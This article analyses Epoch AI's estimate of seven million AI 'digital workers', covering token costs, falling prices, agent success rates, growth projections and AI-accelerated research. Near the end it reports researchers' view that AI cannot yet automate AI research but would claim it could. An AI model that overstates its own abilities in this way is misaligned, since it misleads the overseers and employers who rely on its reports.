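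Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 concurrent DeepSeek V4 Pro agents per GB300, compared with 1.4 on the older H200. If Li used a figure close to 57.5, the 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million GB300 equivalents. The frontier estimate would then be only one to five agents per chip.

The 2026 figures of 140 million to 720 million are not comparable with the 2025 figure of 7 million, so they don't show that the digital workforce grew 20-fold or 100-fold in a year. The 2026 figures cover the whole world, include chips that had not yet been made, and assume that every chip runs agents. The 2025 figure covers only the part of one company's existing hardware that it used for inference.

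Li and Bye also use a different unit from Epoch AI. They compare hours worked, regardless of how much an agent gets done, while a digital worker is a day's worth of completed work. An agent running nonstop at 20 to 60 tokens a second would produce 1.7 to 5.2 million tokens a day. Epoch AI's median implies 2.7 million tokens per digital worker, so the agent would count as 0.6 to 1.9 digital workers, but as 4.2 employees if measured by hours worked.

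## What the number implies for jobs, growth and AI research

Seven million digital workers would be more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, which has 2.1 million people. AI can affect jobs as soon as it does some tasks more cheaply than people. Explosive economic growth would require AI that can replace workers entirely, and far more chips. AI research would suddenly accelerate only if a company put its digital workers on research and found useful work for millions of them.

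### The cost of an hour's debugging

Epoch AI gives the example of a software engineer who takes an hour to debug some code and earns $50 to $100 for it. GPT-5 uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens on such a task, at $10 per million output tokens:

100,000 tokens × $10 per million = $1

1 million tokens × $10 per million = $10.

The AI is 5 to 100 times cheaper than human workers. If it could also do a good part of the work of software engineers and remote workers, Epoch AI thinks the cost difference could affect the jobs of tens of millions of people. Seven million digital workers would be enough for that, because they wouldn't have to take over whole jobs.

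The comparison leaves out failures and supervision. Suppose a company lets the AI try first, has an engineer check the result, and gives the engineer the task if the AI has failed. This saves money when

p > (a + c) ÷ w

where p is the AI's chance of success, a is the cost of its attempt, c is the cost of the check, and w is the cost of having the engineer do the task from the start. Take an engineer who earns $75 an hour and an attempt that costs $10. If the check takes ten minutes, the AI has to succeed more than 30% of the time. If it takes half an hour, the threshold is 63%, and cutting the cost of the attempt to $1 only lowers it to 51%. At these prices the engineer's time matters more than the tokens. The formula also assumes that the check catches every failure, and a missed bug can cost far more than the hour saved.

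### What has happened to prices

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. For example, an OpenAI reasoning model released in January 2025 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

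The price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest, by 66% a quarter, just after AI first reaches that level, and about half as fast two years later, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). If the price of debugging fell at the average rate of 13-fold a year, the task that cost $1 to $10 in autumn 2025 would have cost 8 to 77 cents a year later.

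Prices may not have fallen that fast for most paid work. The five benchmarks cover math, science and games of skill, which are tidier, and Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower decline. Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and used benchmark scores to adjust them for quality. The adjusted price fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. The results differ partly because Roodman looks for the cheapest way to reach a score, while Zhu estimates how prices move across the market. The choice of benchmarks also matters a lot. When Zhu left out those flagged for contamination, meaning that models may have seen the questions in training, the result changed by 0.49 log points a year.

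Zhu also calculated the price per completed task, which is closer to what an employer cares about. That price stopped falling because reasoning models increased the number of tokens used per task faster than the price per token fell.

These findings are compatible if buyers differ. A company whose tasks GPT-5 could already do can switch to whichever cheap model now does them and may see something like Roodman's decline, but a company that always buys the best model won't. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, four times GPT-5's price, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). At that price, the same 100,000 to 1 million tokens would cost $4 to $40, though Fable 5.2 can do harder tasks and may need a different number of tokens. More generally, much of the recent progress on benchmarks has required costlier models, according to *The Price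 of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025).

### How far AI can replace workers now

Cheap tokens threaten a job only if the AI does the work well enough. In November 2026, Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work and reported the results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the models met the institute's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. After a similar test in October, Epoch AI concluded that the best models handle well-defined tasks reliably but fail at more open-ended ones.

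One research institute is a small sample, and other employers might accept rougher work. But the result fits what Mollick (2026), a more enthusiastic observer, reports in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, defined as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do with a computer, but points out that this definition excludes most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

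OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers handed to its agents. In October the agents completed without human intervention an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026).

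The 46% is a share of the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, which probably suit agents better than research as a whole does. The mix of tasks also changed over those months, so part of the change may be that researchers got better at choosing what to delegate. Success also varied widely by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference.

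An AI that succeeds 46% of the time can still be worth paying for. By the formula above, if a three-hour task costs $225 in an engineer's time, trying the AI first saves money as long as running the AI and checking its work cost less than about $100 in total.

OpenAI's agents are not especially cheap, however. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of them a day at list prices, and the average researcher ran them for 5.7 eight-hour workdays each day. That works out to about $53 per hour of agent time, within the $50 to $100 that Epoch AI assumed for a human engineer. This figure is crude because it divides a median by an average and OpenAI doesn't pay list prices. An agent may also do several hours of human work in one hour. But the $1 to $10 from 2025 looks like a poor guide to what companies now spend on the hardest work they give to AI.

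### From 7 million workers to 3.5 billion

Seven million digital workers would equal 0.2% of the world's 3.5 billion workers. Epoch AI concluded that so few could not drive explosive growth, even if they could do everything people do. In Erdil and Besiroglu's growth model, which raises labor to the power of 0.7, adding seven million workers would increase the world's output by about 0.14%. Even 300 million, the top of Epoch AI's interval, would produce a one-time increase of about 6%.

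What could make growth explosive is continued multiplication. Suppose the digital workforce grew 3.4-fold a year, the recent growth rate of the world's AI arithmetic capacity:

7 million × 3.4^5 ≈ 3.2 billion.

Digital workers would match the human workforce of 3.5 billion after 5.1 years, in late 2030. The table shows how long this would take from other starting points in the 90% interval. Its outer columns use the growth rates Li found for computing power (2.6) and for the capacity to run agents (4.6).

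| Digital workers in autumn 2025 | Growing 2.6× a year | Growing 3.4× a year | Growing 4.6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 9.5 years | 7.4 years | 5.9 years |
| 7 million | 6.5 years | 5.1 years | 4.1 years |
| 300 million | 2.6 years | 2.0 years | 1.6 years |

At the middle growth rate, the 750-fold uncertainty about the starting number shifts the date by only about five years. The date depends more on the growth rate, and on whether AI can replace workers at all, than on whether the right count was 7 million or 30 million.

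Economic growth could become explosive before digital workers matched human workers in number. The middle case reaches 800 million digital workers in just under four years. If that number grew 3.4-fold over the next year, the world's total workforce, human and digital, would rise from 4.3 billion to 6.2 billion. Output would grow by about 30% that year, even without new offices or factories.

All of this assumes that digital workers can do any job, including physical ones, and that each will keep needing the same number of tokens. It also assumes that OpenAI keeps using the same share of its chips for inference and that somebody pays for the expansion. In Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Josh You estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing power is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Five years of threefold growth would raise OpenAI's spending from $13 billion a year in mid-2025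 to about $3.2 trillion a year.

The most important assumption is that digital workers can fully replace human ones. If AI could do exactly half the work in every job, and each job needed both halves, people could spend all their time on the other half. Output could then at most double, whether there were 3.5 billion digital workers or 35 billion.

### Whether customers will pay for the agents

Li and Bye estimated that the computing power built from 2025 through 2027 would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year if only 20% of it ran models for paying customers at current API prices. By comparison, the leading developers' revenues would reach roughly $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 if they kept growing fivefold a year, as they have recently.

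The implied wage is a useful check on these totals. If the totals refer to the 30 million to 60 million Claude Fable 5 agents in Epoch AI's count, 20% of those is 6 million to 12 million agents, each of which would have to earn about $50 an hour, day and night. That is close to the $53 from OpenAI's researchers. Customers might pay that much for an agent that does the work of a good programmer or lawyer, but for work that a person does for $20 an hour, the agent would have to be at least two and a half times as productive as that person.

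Prices may also fall before the chips are all running. At Roodman's rate of 47% a quarter, the price of what these agents do today would fall 24-fold in the five quarters to the end of 2027, and the same agents would earn $110 billion to $220 billion. That is too low as a forecast, because part of the price decline comes from running more agents on each chip, which adds revenue, and because developers will replace today's models with better ones that they can charge more for. But the revenue estimate depends on customers wanting the better models.

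Data from the payments company Ramp suggest that some businesses don't always choose the most advanced AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that the average price American businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents in September. The share of their usage that went to the most advanced models fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September.

Li and Bye leave open whether demand will grow fast enough to prevent a glut of agents. A glut would be bad for the companies that paid for the chips. It could also be worse for workers than a shortage of agents, because owners of idle hardware would cut their prices, making AI even cheaper for every task it can do.

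### Seven million AI researchers

A company could also have its digital workers do AI research. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI labs had around 10,000 employees in total in 2025. Not all of them were researchers, so 7 million digital workers would outnumber the labs' human researchers by at least 700 to one.

Digital researchers who found a way to halve the tokens needed for a day's work would double their own number on the same chips. If each further halving took less than twice as much research as the one before, the growing workforce would finish each one sooner, and progress would keep speeding up. If each took more than twice as much, progress would slow down. A runaway version of this loop, driven by better software rather than new chips, is called a software intelligence explosion.

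The calculation assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much research. In practice they duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results, so growth models often raise the number of researchers to a power below one. If that power is 0.5, 700 times as many researchers do only 26 times as much research. If it is 0.2, they do less than four times as much. The loop also becomes harder to sustain. At a power of 0.5, progress slows if each halving takes more than 1.4 times as much research as the last, rather than more than twice as much.

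Computing power for experiments is another limit. OpenAI had about 620,000 H100 equivalents for research and training in autumn 2025. That is about 60 chips each for 10,000 people, but less than a tenth of a chip each for 7 million digital researchers. They would mostly be waiting for hardware, unless they could learn more from small experiments or worked on problems that need few experiments.

Running fewer, faster copies partly solves the problem of dividing up the work. The million copies in AI 2027's forecast, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, would need only 6% of their company's computing power. At 500 words a second each, they would produce about 58 trillion tokens a day. By Epoch AI's conversion, that is about 21 million digital workers, only three times the 2025 estimate. But AI 2027 assumes that the copies are better than the best human researchers, and each could do 50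 days' thinking in a day, which helps with steps that must be done in order. Faster thinking doesn't shorten training runs, so if half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments, even infinitely fast researchers would only double its speed.

The gains labs have reported so far are closer to these modest figures than to a 700-fold acceleration. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the difference. The Rundown AI notes that this was not a controlled experiment and that research with less clear goals may not speed up as much. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents, suggesting that they value the agents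 highly but not as much as hundreds of extra colleagues.

The labs also use far fewer agents for research than their hardware could run. If all 10,000 employees ran agents for 5.7 workdays a day, the average for OpenAI's researchers, the total would be 57,000 agent workdays, less than 1% of 7 million. Judgment seems to be scarcer than hardware, since OpenAI's researchers complained about their agents' research judgment and about "AI slop". They also credited people with the ideas that the company sampled from those behind GPT-6 Astra. That may be changing, because they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. In October 2026, Epoch AI's David Owen and Lynette Bye said that AI could not yet automate AI research, but that it would claim it could.

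### Why the count could be too low

Epoch AI suggests that as AI takes on more human tasks, the number of digital workers will become a lower bound on its economic impact, because AI will also do things that no person can. A result that no human could have produced can't be converted into days of human work. Mowshowitz mentions two open problems in theoretical physics that Fable 5.2 solved. The value of those solutions has little to do with how many tokens the model used.

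The other reason is that copies could share what they learn. A person who picks up a skill at work has to teach it to colleagues one by one, while a company could give every copy of a model the same improvement at once. Millions of digital workers might then quickly gain skills they lack and take on more kinds of tasks.

So far the models seem to have learned little that they could share. In July 2026, Bogaart and colleagues described EBR-bench, a test in which models repeatedly play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers. Epoch AI found little evidence that the models learned from experience. Companies can instead collect records of their agents' work and train the next model on them, but each improvement then has to wait for a new round of training.

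The lower bound also holds only if the digital workers have work to do and somebody to check it.
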